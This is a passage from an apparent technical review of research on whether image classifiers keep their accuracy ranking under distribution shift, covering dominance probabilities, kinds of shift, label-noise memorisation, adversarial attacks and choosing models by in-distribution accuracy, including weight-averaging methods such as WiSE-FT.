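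*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) turns this idea into a theorem. Mania and Sra define the dominance probability of two models as the share of images that the less accurate one gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. In the ideal case above, it is zero. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. If models with 70% and 80% accuracy made their mistakes independently, the dominance probability would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%.

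For 30 CIFAR-10 models, the dominance probabilities were all below 8%, and most were no higher than 4%. This is weaker evidence of similarity, because most of these models are so accurate that the probabilities could hardly be large. Even if models with 93% and 96% accuracy made independent mistakes, the dominance probability would be only 0.93 × 0.04 = 3.7%. However, Mania and Sra cite earlier measurements in which CIFAR-10 models agreed more often than independent mistakes would explain.

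The theorem also limits how much the shift may change the pattern of mistakes. Any three models divide the images into eight groups, according to which of the three get them right. Six groups remain after leaving out the images that all three get right or all three get wrong. A group with a share p of the old ImageNet images had a share between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008 of the ImageNet-V2 images. For example, a group with 10% of the old images had between 6.4% and 14.6% of the new ones. For 95% of the groups, the range was narrower, between p − 0.005 and 1.25p + 0.005.

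On CIFAR-10.1 the upper limit was 2.7p + 0.02, so a group with 2% of the old images could have up to 7.4% of the new ones. Mania and Sra note that a limit this high is necessary only for groups with at most 3% of the old images. Still, the claim that the shift hardly changes the pattern of mistakes is only roughly true on ImageNet and wrong for some small groups on CIFAR-10.

Neither similar mistakes nor a small shift is enough without the other, as Mania and Sra show with three imaginary models:

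| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| After a large shift, with all dominance probabilities zero | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| After a shift within the ImageNet limits, with independent mistakes | 65% | 57% | 83% |

In the last row, models 1 and 2 have swapped places. If the dominance probabilities were zero and the shift stayed within the ImageNet limits, model 2 would be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two models. With dominance probabilities of up to 5%, a numerical search gives a maximum distance of 8.4 points.

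Real ImageNet models are much closer to a line than this, within 1 point of the best probit fit. The theorem explains why the models fall roughly on a line, but not why they fall so close to it. Its conditions also aren't necessary for a line. Mania and Sra left out a 67th model, of an older type called Fisher vectors, because it would have made the two ImageNet test sets look far apart, but that model also lies near the line.

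They also leave open whether the models are so similar because of the training data, the type of model or something else. Some of the similarity could come from testing mostly models trained in similar ways, the practice that Teney and colleagues criticised.

### Images on which better models do worse

Instead of averaging over a test set, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, examined images one at a time. They trained the same network many times and tested it repeatedly during training. For each image they plotted the share of runs that got it right against the network's overall accuracy at that point. They call this curve the image's accuracy profile, and distinguish four types:

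- Even weak networks get an easy image right.
- Even the best networks get a hard image wrong.
- On a compatible image, the share of correct runs rises in step with overall accuracy.
- On a non-monotone image, the share falls over some range while overall accuracy rises.

One non-monotone image shows a Dalmatian with a football. Weaker networks give the expected label, "Dalmatian", while better ones also detect the ball and output that label instead. Ambiguous or wrong labels like this one explain some non-monotone images, but not all.

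Kaplun and colleagues point out that images which better classifiers are more likely to get wrong contradict the difficulty model of Recht and colleagues. In that model, the probability of classifying any given image correctly, Φ(s − τ), always rises with skill. The model also implies that all classifiers rank the images in the same order of difficulty. It may still describe averages well, because the few images that break the pattern hardly affect them.

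To build the CIFAR-10-Neg test set, Kaplun and colleagues kept only the CINIC-10 test images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly, which removed most images with wrong or ambiguous labels. For each of the ten classes, they then chose the 100 images whose ResNet-18 profiles declined most. As ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, its accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. Choosing the images this way guarantees a decline for ResNet-18, but accuracy also fell for DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used to choose them. Accuracies of 60% and 80% are low for CIFAR-10, so the result does not establish that the decline would continue among today's best models.

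On CINIC-10 as a whole, the accuracies of ordinary models still fall close to a line. This is compatible with the theorem of Mania and Sra, which allows better models to do worse on some images as long as those images are rare and the shift does not make them much more common. CIFAR-10-Neg consists almost entirely of such images, so it does not meet this condition. It also violates the condition in the theorem of Miller and colleagues that the shift be independent of the models, because Kaplun and colleagues chose its images by looking at what networks got wrong.

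The profiles also partly explain why models are similar. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch had profiles much closer to those of a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch than to those of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining also removed nearly all non-monotone profiles, and pretrained networks improved on CIFAR-10-Neg as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. This is unsurprising for fine-tuned CLIP, since CIFAR-10-Neg contains only images that CLIP classified correctly, but ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet improved too. Training data thus seems to matter more than architecture in determining which mistakes a network makes, although both architectures in this comparison are convolutional.

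### Unusual models and web-trained models

The three explanations agree about ordinary models but differ about others:

| Cause of the line | Models with unusual mistakes | Models trained on web images |
|---|---|---|
| Image difficulty | Should not exist, since all models find the same images hard | On the usual line, but further up |
| Direction of the shift | On the line if their training is unrelated to the shift | Above the line if their training data contains information about the shift |
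| Similar mistakes | Can be above or below the line | Can leave the line if their mistakes differ from those of other models |

The mixture of PNASNet's answers and random labels described earlier is a simple example of a model with unusual mistakes. If PNASNet gets right everything that AlexNet does, the mixture gets right about half of the 26% of ImageNet images that only PNASNet gets right. Its dominance probability with AlexNet is then about 13%, higher than for any of the 2,145 pairs that Mania and Sra measured. The mixture is also more than 5 points above the line, although neither PNASNet's training nor the random labels contain any information about the new images. Unusual mistakes can therefore be enough to move a model off the line, at least an artificial model.

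Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP, too, is above the line because its mistakes are unusual. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with a small zero-shot CLIP model and with BiT, a large ResNet that Google had pretrained on its JFT images. They stopped fine-tuning BiT on ImageNet when its effective robustness was highest. Both models had higher dominance probabilities than any ordinary ImageNet model, and the limits on how much the shift changes the pattern of mistakes still held. The ordinary models all misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet validation images, but BiT classified 10% of these correctly and CLIP about 8%.

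Andreassen and colleagues conclude that such models have a different scale of difficulty. This contradicts the idea that all models share one scale, but one could keep the difficulty model by giving each kind of training data its own scale. The line would then describe models trained on similar data, and we would have no reason to expect models trained on other data to follow it.

Unusual mistakes do not always lead to effective robustness. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP still had higher dominance probabilities than ordinary models, but its effective robustness was close to zero. Exposure to the shift during training may also matter, since accuracy on renditions depends heavily on the drawings in a web-collected training set. Web images can both change a model's mistakes and expose it to the shift, so the high accuracy of web-trained models does not show which matters more.

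To test whether the line arises because ordinary models are similar, researchers could train networks with a penalty that pushes them to make different mistakes, then test them on ImageNet-V2. They would train only on the usual ImageNet images, so the training data would contain no information about the new ones. If useful networks with unusual mistakes fell off the line, similarity among ordinary models would have to be part of its cause. If they stayed on it, similarity could not be the main cause. Teney and colleagues trained classifiers with a related penalty, but they used Camelyon17, where even ordinary models do not form a line.

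A companion experiment would train models on web photographs, after removing everything that resembles the shifted test set, and measure the dominance probabilities again. If these models still made unusual mistakes but fell back to the line, then information about the shift must have lifted the original models above it.

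## Which kinds of shift preserve the ranking of models

Every proposed cause of the line allows for exceptions, so it matters how common they are. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, made the broadest survey. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet. Each network learned from one of 36 image collections, and they tested it on held-out images from that collection and on other collections with the same classes. This gave 172 pairs of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets. The plots showed four patterns:

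- Rising: networks with higher ID accuracy have higher OOD accuracy.
- Vertical: networks with nearly the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, have very different OOD accuracies.
- Flat: ID accuracy varies, but every network does badly on the OOD images.
- None: the points form a cloud without a trend.

Wenzel and colleagues describe the patterns by group of collections, which allows a rough count.

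| Images | Pairs | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (six styles) | 30 | Rising, with rare exceptions |
| OfficeHome (four styles) | 12 | Rising |
| Satellite, wildlife and cell images from *WILDS* | 3 | Rising |
| PACS (four styles) | 12 | Rising or vertical |
| VLCS (four sources of photographs) | 12 | Rising or vertical |
| SVIRO (rendered interiors of ten car models) | 90 | Almost always vertical |
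| Camelyon17 | 1 | Vertical |
| Terra Incognita (four wildlife cameras) | 12 | Flat or none |

Wenzel and colleagues conclude that a rising line between ID and OOD accuracy is not typical. This is true across their pairs of ID and OOD datasets, but more than half of those pairs come from SVIRO, which tests a network on a different car model from the one it was trained on. Counting the four *WILDS* datasets separately gives ten tasks, of which five show a rising trend in almost all pairs and two more show it in some. The rank correlation between ID and OOD accuracy averages about 0.49 across the ten tasks, weighted equally.

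Averaging also changes the vertical pattern. For each of the nine designs, Wenzel and colleagues picked the version with the best ID validation accuracy and averaged its errors over all pairs in a task. On SVIRO, the designs' average ID errors range from 1.4% to 4.7%, and their OOD errors from 21.8% to 27.4%. The rank correlation calculated from these averages is 0.85, and even on Terra Incognita it is 0.75. On SVIRO, ID accuracy is thus a fairly good guide to which design will do best across many cars, though it predicts poorly which network will do best in one particular car.

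Wenzel and colleagues reject the explanation that the ID images are too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. They argue that the same networks should then lead on every OOD dataset, whereas the order looked largely random. However, the averages suggest that easy ID images are at least part of the explanation.

Higher ID accuracy did not systematically go with lower OOD accuracy in any of the 172 pairs. Wenzel and colleagues therefore recommend maximising ID accuracy, and add that accuracy on a further OOD dataset, where one is available, predicts OOD accuracy even better. Accuracy on artificially corrupted ID images was a poor substitute, since its average correlation with OOD accuracy fell from 0.44 to 0.01 after a correction for ordinary ID accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues accept that trade-offs may exist, but expect them to be uncommon on test sets that were not designed to produce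 them.

### New kinds of image and changed associations

The absence of reversals may be related to the kind of shift in these collections. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. In a diversity shift, some features, such as a drawing style, appear only in the training images or only in the test images. In a correlation shift, the same features appear in both but go with different classes. Both definitions concern only features that do not determine the class, such as style or background. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction.

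Let p be the distribution of such a feature z in the training source and q its distribution in the test source. Ye and colleagues measure the two shifts by

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one source,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values that occur in both,

where the sum runs over the classes y. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that half of the training pictures show grass and half show sand, and that 90% of the animals on grass are cows and 90% of those on sand are camels. If the test pictures swap these associations, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If all the test pictures show snow instead, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

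Swapping the grass and sand backgrounds can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier calculation with a reversed spurious feature. Snow is evidence for neither animal. A classifier that depends on grass and sand may do badly on snow, which can weaken the trend or scatter the points, but the background does not systematically push it towards the wrong answer.

Ye and colleagues estimated the shifts in real datasets by training a network to tell training images from test images, then comparing the distributions of the features it learned. The table shows their estimates alongside the relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

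| Test images | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Relation of ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 | Rising |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | Rising |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | Rising or vertical |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | Flat or none |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | Vertical |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | Rising, very close to a line |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | Sometimes reversed |

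The datasets in the first five rows are also in the survey by Wenzel and colleagues, and diversity shift dominates in all of them. A survey of such datasets would be unlikely to find reversals, however many networks it included. Among these five, the trend weakens as the diversity shift grows, though five datasets are too few to establish a rule.

ImageNet-V2 does not fit this pattern, because models keep nearly the same order on it even though its estimated correlation shift is almost as large as that of Colored MNIST, whose makers deliberately changed the link between colour and class. The estimate may be wrong. ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, which is very few for estimating a distribution, and the estimated value for Camelyon17, 1.07 with an error of 0.80, exceeds the theoretical maximum. But even if the estimate for ImageNet-V2 is correct, the ranking could stay the same,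 because a changed association affects the ranking only if some models rely on it more than others.

The kind of shift also affects which training algorithm looks best. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 algorithms designed for OOD accuracy. The algorithms that beat ordinary training overall under diversity shift lost to it under correlation shift. On Colored MNIST, which has correlation shift, ordinary training scored 29.9% and invariant risk minimisation 60.2%, while guessing would score 50%. On the two more realistic datasets with correlation shift, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than about 2 points.

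### Memorised label noise

A misleading cue does not always reverse the ranking of models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that this also depended on whether the training labels contained errors and whether the models had memorised them.

In one experiment, small networks of different widths learned to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's colour was more closely linked to the label in the training images than in the OOD images. Some of the training labels were corrupted, and every network was trained until it fitted all the labels, including the corrupted ones, then tested on images with correct labels. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were corrupted, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

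The other experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site. Sanyal and colleagues chose the training images so that 90% came from a region of the world assigned to their class. They tested the models on later images without this artificial link. They also corrupted training labels with a probability of 50%. The roughly 400 models were ResNets and DenseNets with different widths and training settings.

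| Training labels | Region linked to class | Models fit all training labels | Relation of ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Half corrupted | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Half corrupted | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker |
| Half corrupted | No | Yes | Almost none |

Models in the third row stopped training early, had stronger measures against overfitting or were narrower. Early stopping thus restored the positive correlation, although the labels were just as noisy. In the last row, memorised noise destroyed the trend even without an artificial link between region and class, but the trend turned negative only with that link.

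Memorisation has this effect because the features that determine the true class cannot help a model fit a wrong label, so the model has to use other details of the image, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Relying on these details does little harm on images from the same source, but a shift can change them.

Their theorem describes when such a shift changes the sign of a linear classifier's score, the weighted sum of the features. The shift changes only nuisance features. The theorem has three conditions:

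1. The classifier gives each nuisance feature that it uses a weight of at least some minimum size, and none of these weights is too large.
2. On average, the shift moves these features in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Scores that were positive before the shift are small enough for the combined movement to turn them negative.

Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ be the average movement against the weights, σ the random variation in the movement, and C the highest score before the shift. The probability that an image with a positive score gets a negative one is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

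Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 1, this guarantees an error probability of 22% for 50 nuisance features and 99% for 100. Many small dependences can therefore increase error as much as one large one.

More training data does not necessarily improve out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger training set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them for the model to memorise. In a simulation with 20% label noise, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

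The simulation is weaker evidence than the satellite experiment. Sanyal and colleagues moved each nuisance feature against the sign of its weight in the trained classifier, so every classifier faced a shift designed to hurt it. Miller and colleagues' theorem excludes such shifts, and the correlation became positive again as the direction of the shift approached a right angle to the weights. The satellite images did not depend on the models, but a noise level of 50% is extreme, and most of the regularised ImageNet networks in the earlier comparison fitted only 90% to 94% of their training labels. The experiments show that a reversal is possible with ordinary networks, but they give little reason to expect one on ImageNet.

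### Adversarial perturbations

An attacker who computes a change to fool a particular classifier satisfies the theorem's second condition by design. Such a change can reverse a ranking that random changes preserve, as a small example shows. Let the label y be +1 or −1. One classifier uses a single strong feature, with mean y and standard deviation 0.8. The other averages 100 weak features, each with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1. Both predict y from the sign of the result, and all noise is independent.

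| Classifier | Unchanged | Each feature moves 0.3 up or down at random | Each feature moves 0.3 in the worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong feature | 89% | 88% | 81% |
| 100 weak features | 98% | 97% | 16% |

Random changes to 100 features largely cancel out in their average. An attacker can push all the features in the same direction and move the average by 0.3, which is enough to change its sign because it is only 0.2 from zero.

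Image classifiers show a similar conflict. Under a strong adversarial attack, a network with ordinary training may get almost every picture wrong, however high its standard accuracy. Adversarial training protects a network much better but usually lowers its standard accuracy somewhat. Ranking both kinds of network together by standard accuracy would therefore put many of the most vulnerable ones at the top.

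In Wenzel and colleagues' survey, adversarial error closely followed ordinary error, which appears to contradict this. But they fine-tuned all their networks without adversarial training and used very small attacks. The larger of their two attacks had a total length of 0.02. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so if these run from 0 to 1, the attack changes a typical value by about 0.00005, or a hundredth of one grey level. An attack this weak mostly affects pictures that the network was already close to getting wrong.

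In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models (large image encoders trained on tissue slides) and two ResNets on worst-case changes to medical images. For each of eleven kinds of change, such as noise or rotation, they searched for the version that raised a model's loss most within a set limit. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random tumour image above a random tumour-free one (0.5 for guessing), and averaged it over limits from weak to strong.

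| Kind of change | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Noise, brightness, compression | About 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Staining and colour | About 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Blur, rotation, cropping, zoom | About 0.8 to 1.0 |

On average, even specialised encoders did about as well as guessing under worst-case changes to noise, brightness or compression. Larger models were only slightly more robust, with correlations between size and robustness of 0.15 to 0.55, depending on the dataset. Yajnik and colleagues compare robustness with model size, not in-distribution accuracy, so their results don't show whether more accurate models are more or less fragile.

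### Household objects around the world

The differences between homes in different countries are a natural shift, not one designed to fool a classifier. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on two collections of pictures of household objects. DollarStreet has 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six world regions. In both, the people who took the pictures also labelled them. The table shows how much accuracy rose on each test set for every 10-point gain in ImageNet accuracy, and how closely the models followed that trend.

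| Test set | Gain in points | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 11.8 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 14.6 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.7 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 15.0 | 0.74 |
| DollarStreet | 5.3 | 0.93 |

ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on DollarStreet better than it predicts accuracy on sketches or renditions. Someone choosing a model for pictures like those in DollarStreet would do well to follow the ImageNet ranking, but should expect only about half of each gain in ImageNet accuracy to carry over.

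On DollarStreet, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for pictures from Europe as for pictures from Africa, and the gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Much of that increase was between the weakest models and the rest, as ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. Better models still did better on the African pictures, so the ranking held in both regions. By contrast, OODSelect found groups of images on which better models do worse.

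On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates across regions, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict the size of the gap between them. The widening of the gap on DollarStreet may therefore depend on the particular objects and homes in that collection. In early experiments, Richards and colleagues reduced the gap by more than two-thirds on both collections by retraining only the last layer on more representative pictures.

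### Tissue images from dissimilar groups

Yajnik and colleagues also used linear probes to test their pathology models on tissue unlike the training images. Researchers normally divide a dataset into parts at random, train on all but one and test on the one left out. Yajnik and colleagues instead grouped similar images within each class and put each group into a single part, so the test images always differed from the training images.

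Average AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.23, depending on the dataset. The largest drop was on a dataset where random division puts images of the same patients into both training and test sets, so some of that drop reflects an inflated initial AUC. The better foundation models lost about 0.07 on average, while ResNets and some smaller foundation models lost up to 0.36. Foundation models therefore stayed broadly ahead of ResNets. Across all the models, size was only weakly correlated with AUC on the dissimilar images (0.22), and models with more than a billion parameters did no better than medium-sized ones. As with the worst-case changes, the study does not test ID accuracy as a predictor.

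Other recent work measures whether a pathology encoder groups images by tissue type or by the hospital they came from. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), fine-tuning made every tested encoder more robust by this measure, raising one encoder's score from 0.47 to 0.81, and also improved performance on other pathology benchmarks. This is evidence that accuracy does not generally conflict with robustness to hospital differences. But *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) finds no encoder that is robust on all kinds of image. An encoder's typical result, how often it fails and how severe its worst failures are can vary partly independently, so the choice of measure can change which encoder ranks highest.

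### Rankings of general-purpose models

Rankings can also change from one visual task to another. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of models that accept both images and text, GPT-6-Astra ranked first on 11 of 21 visual abilities and tied for first on three more, but Qwen-3.8-Max beat it on colour perception. An overall ranking may therefore not hold for a task that depends mainly on one ability.

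### The evidence by kind of shift

In the table, "strong" means many models or several datasets support the answer, and "weak" means the evidence is indirect or comes from very few cases.

| Kind of shift | Is the ranking preserved? | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt test set | Yes, except between models with very similar accuracy | Miller and colleagues: R² above 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Strong |
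| Later satellite images | Yes | Miller and colleagues: R² of 0.98; also rising in the survey by Wenzel and colleagues | Moderate: one dataset |
| New style, such as clip art or sketches | Usually | Wenzel and colleagues: rising for nearly all pairs in DomainNet and OfficeHome, and some in PACS | Strong |
| Artificial corruptions | Often, depending on the type | R² of 0.99 for fog but 0.44 for unstructured pixel noise on CIFAR-10; broadly the same order on LAION-C | Moderate |
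| New wildlife cameras | Sometimes | Rising in *WILDS*, flat or no trend in Terra Incognita | Moderate |
| New hospital or dissimilar tissue | Not reliably | Wide spread on Camelyon17; Yajnik and colleagues find foundation models ahead of ResNets | Moderate for Camelyon17, weak for newer models |
| Homes in other countries | Yes on average, with smaller gains | Richards and colleagues: R² of 0.93 on DollarStreet | Strong for the average, weak for a widening regional gap |
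| Cues that go with different classes | Can reverse | Ye and colleagues on the mechanism; Waterbirds as an example | Strong that it can happen, weak on how often |
| Misleading cue plus memorised label noise | Reversed in both experiments | Sanyal and colleagues: Colored MNIST and about 400 satellite models | Strong for heavy noise, weak for ordinary datasets |
| Adversarial perturbations | No, unless the attacks are tiny | Adversarial training trades standard accuracy for protection; Wenzel and colleagues on tiny attacks | Strong for mixtures of ordinary and adversarial training |

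## Whether in-distribution accuracy is enough to choose and fine-tune a model

Suppose a hospital has 20 classifiers to choose from and no labelled images of its own. Its team can measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy on held-out images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but not out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on its own patients. If the team picks the classifier with the highest ID accuracy, it gives up

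selection loss = OOD accuracy of the best candidate − OOD accuracy of the chosen candidate.

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is calculated across all the candidate models, but the selection loss depends only on the model with the highest ID accuracy and the model with the highest OOD accuracy. The loss can therefore be large even when the correlation is strong, or small when it is weak.

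### The case for choosing by ID accuracy

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured something close to this loss. They built the DomainBed suite and trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, each with several styles or sources. They compared ordinary training (ERM) with eight algorithms designed for unfamiliar sources. For each algorithm they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked one in three different ways:

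- ID selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training sources.
- Leave-one-out selection trains again without each training source in turn, and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted source.
- Oracle selection uses labelled images from the test source, which the hospital in the example does not have.

The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent. IRM is invariant risk minimisation, one of the eight special algorithms.

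| Selection | ERM, all seven | Best special algorithm, all seven | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 47.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 46.2 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 52.7 |

No special algorithm beat carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by as much as one point on average, whichever way the researchers selected the settings. Choosing ERM's settings by in-distribution accuracy gave results only about 2 points below those from oracle selection, and better than those from leave-one-out selection.

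However, most of the 2-point average loss came from two of the seven collections. ERM lost 6.5 points on Colored MNIST and 5.5 on Terra Incognita, but an average of only 0.4 on the other five. Terra Incognita showed a flat trend or none between ID and OOD accuracy in the survey by Wenzel and colleagues, and Colored MNIST has a misleading cue. Selecting models by ID accuracy therefore lost little OOD accuracy where ID accuracy is a reasonable guide, and much more where it is not. Teney and colleagues point out that this method must miss the best OOD models when the two accuracies conflict.

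On Colored MNIST, IRM scores 18 points higher with oracle selection than with ID selection, so its advantage is available only to someone who already has labels from the test source. Published comparisons that use oracle selection can therefore mislead, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider an algorithm incomplete unless its designers also specify how to select its settings.

Choosing a model by in-distribution accuracy may lose more out-of-distribution accuracy in a more varied pool than it did in DomainBed. Except on the two digit datasets, every DomainBed candidate was a fine-tuned ResNet-50, and the oracle could choose only among 20 fully trained networks.

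### What fine-tuning does to robustness

The models to choose from often include several versions of one pretrained network with different amounts of fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues tested networks after every pass through the fine-tuning images. The effective robustness of pretrained networks rose to a peak, then fell as ID accuracy approached its final value. Networks trained from scratch never had much effective robustness. The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining data. By the end of fine-tuning, a large ResNet pretrained on Google's JFT images had no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2, although it kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

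This does not mean that the team should stop fine-tuning early, because OOD accuracy kept rising along with ID accuracy in these runs. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the fitted line is

logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.92 × logit(ID accuracy) − 0.49.

Suppose a network partway through fine-tuning has 70% ID and 60% OOD accuracy. The line predicts 57% OOD accuracy, so the network has 3 points of effective robustness. If further fine-tuning raises its ID accuracy to 85% and it falls back to the line, its OOD accuracy will be 75%. The finished network has no effective robustness, but it is 15 points more accurate on the shifted images, so choosing by ID accuracy correctly selects it.

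Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve the effective robustness of fine-tuned networks at high accuracy. In one attempt, they mixed ImageNet pictures into the training data while fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 39% without them, but it kept no more of its effective robustness.

Fine-tuning CLIP can lower OOD accuracy itself. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. The last column of the table shows the result of averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

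| Test set | Original CLIP, zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| *Average of the five shifted sets* | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

The fine-tuned model has higher ImageNet accuracy than the original, so someone selecting on that measure would choose it. It is also more accurate on ImageNet-V2 but less accurate on the other four shifted sets, and the average selection loss over all five is 4.8 points.

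Small changes in training can matter as much. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates led to ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but OOD accuracies up to 8 points apart. ID accuracy hardly distinguishes these two models, so choosing by it could easily pick the one with worse OOD accuracy.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

The method that Wortsman and colleagues propose, WiSE-FT, has three steps:

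1. Save the weights θ₀ of the original model, including a last layer built from the text prompts for the classes.
2. Fine-tune the model as usual to get new weights θ₁.
3. Replace every weight by (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α = 0.5 unless there is a reason to prefer another value.

Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning turns values of 0.20 and 0.30 into 0.25. The averaged model is a single network of the usual size, so it needs no extra compute to run. It had the highest accuracy on all six test sets in the table, so choosing by ID accuracy selects the best model when the averaged one is among the candidates. On six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife cameras, averaging raised OOD accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

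If only the last layer changes during fine-tuning, averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their class scores. The more confident model then tends to determine the prediction. Suppose that for a sketch of a dog, the original CLIP gives "dog" a score of 5 and "cat" 2, while the fine-tuned model gives them 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the averaged model predicts "dog". Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model was more confident on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet.

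This explanation does not apply to a whole network, since averaging two networks trained from different random weights usually produces a network that is no better than guessing. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and apparently stays in a region where the weights in between are also accurate. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports a method for which equal averaging is not close to optimal, possibly because its fine-tuned weights have left that region. Finding the best α for a particular shift would again require labels.

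*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports gains in both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across many CLIP designs. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares another method with several earlier ones.

### Choosing a pretrained network before fine-tuning

A team may not be able to afford to fine-tune every candidate, and may simply start from the pretrained network with the best scores. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tested whether the best network stays the best. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet. They fine-tune a network on one of them and calculate the average change in accuracy on the other seven,

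(1/7) Σ (accuracy on set j after fine-tuning − accuracy on set j before),

then repeat this with each of the eight as the fine-tuning set.

All the networks in the main comparison had already learned ImageNet's classes. Before further fine-tuning, a vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images was the most accurate, scoring 85.5% on ImageNet and an average of 61.5% on the eight shifted sets. The same design trained on ImageNet alone scored 79.2% and 42.7%. But after fine-tuning on small datasets, the LAION network lost so much accuracy on the other sets that it fell below networks with less pretraining, while the network trained on ImageNet alone gained 1.3 points on average.

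The loss grew with the amount of pretraining data, appearing in networks pretrained on 400 million LAION images but not in those pretrained on 100 million. It occurred only in CLIP models, not in the networks pretrained on class labels, so the result is not a general argument against large pretraining datasets. But CLIP can lose the robustness it gets from its training data when a team fine-tunes it on a small dataset, and choosing a network by its ImageNet accuracy before fine-tuning would have meant choosing the wrong one.

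The best remedy depended on the network. Training only the last layer worked best for the one pretrained on two billion images. For the one trained on ImageNet alone, the best remedy was averaging the original weights with those of three differently fine-tuned versions, which raised accuracy on the other sets by 3.9 points.

### Estimating OOD accuracy from agreement

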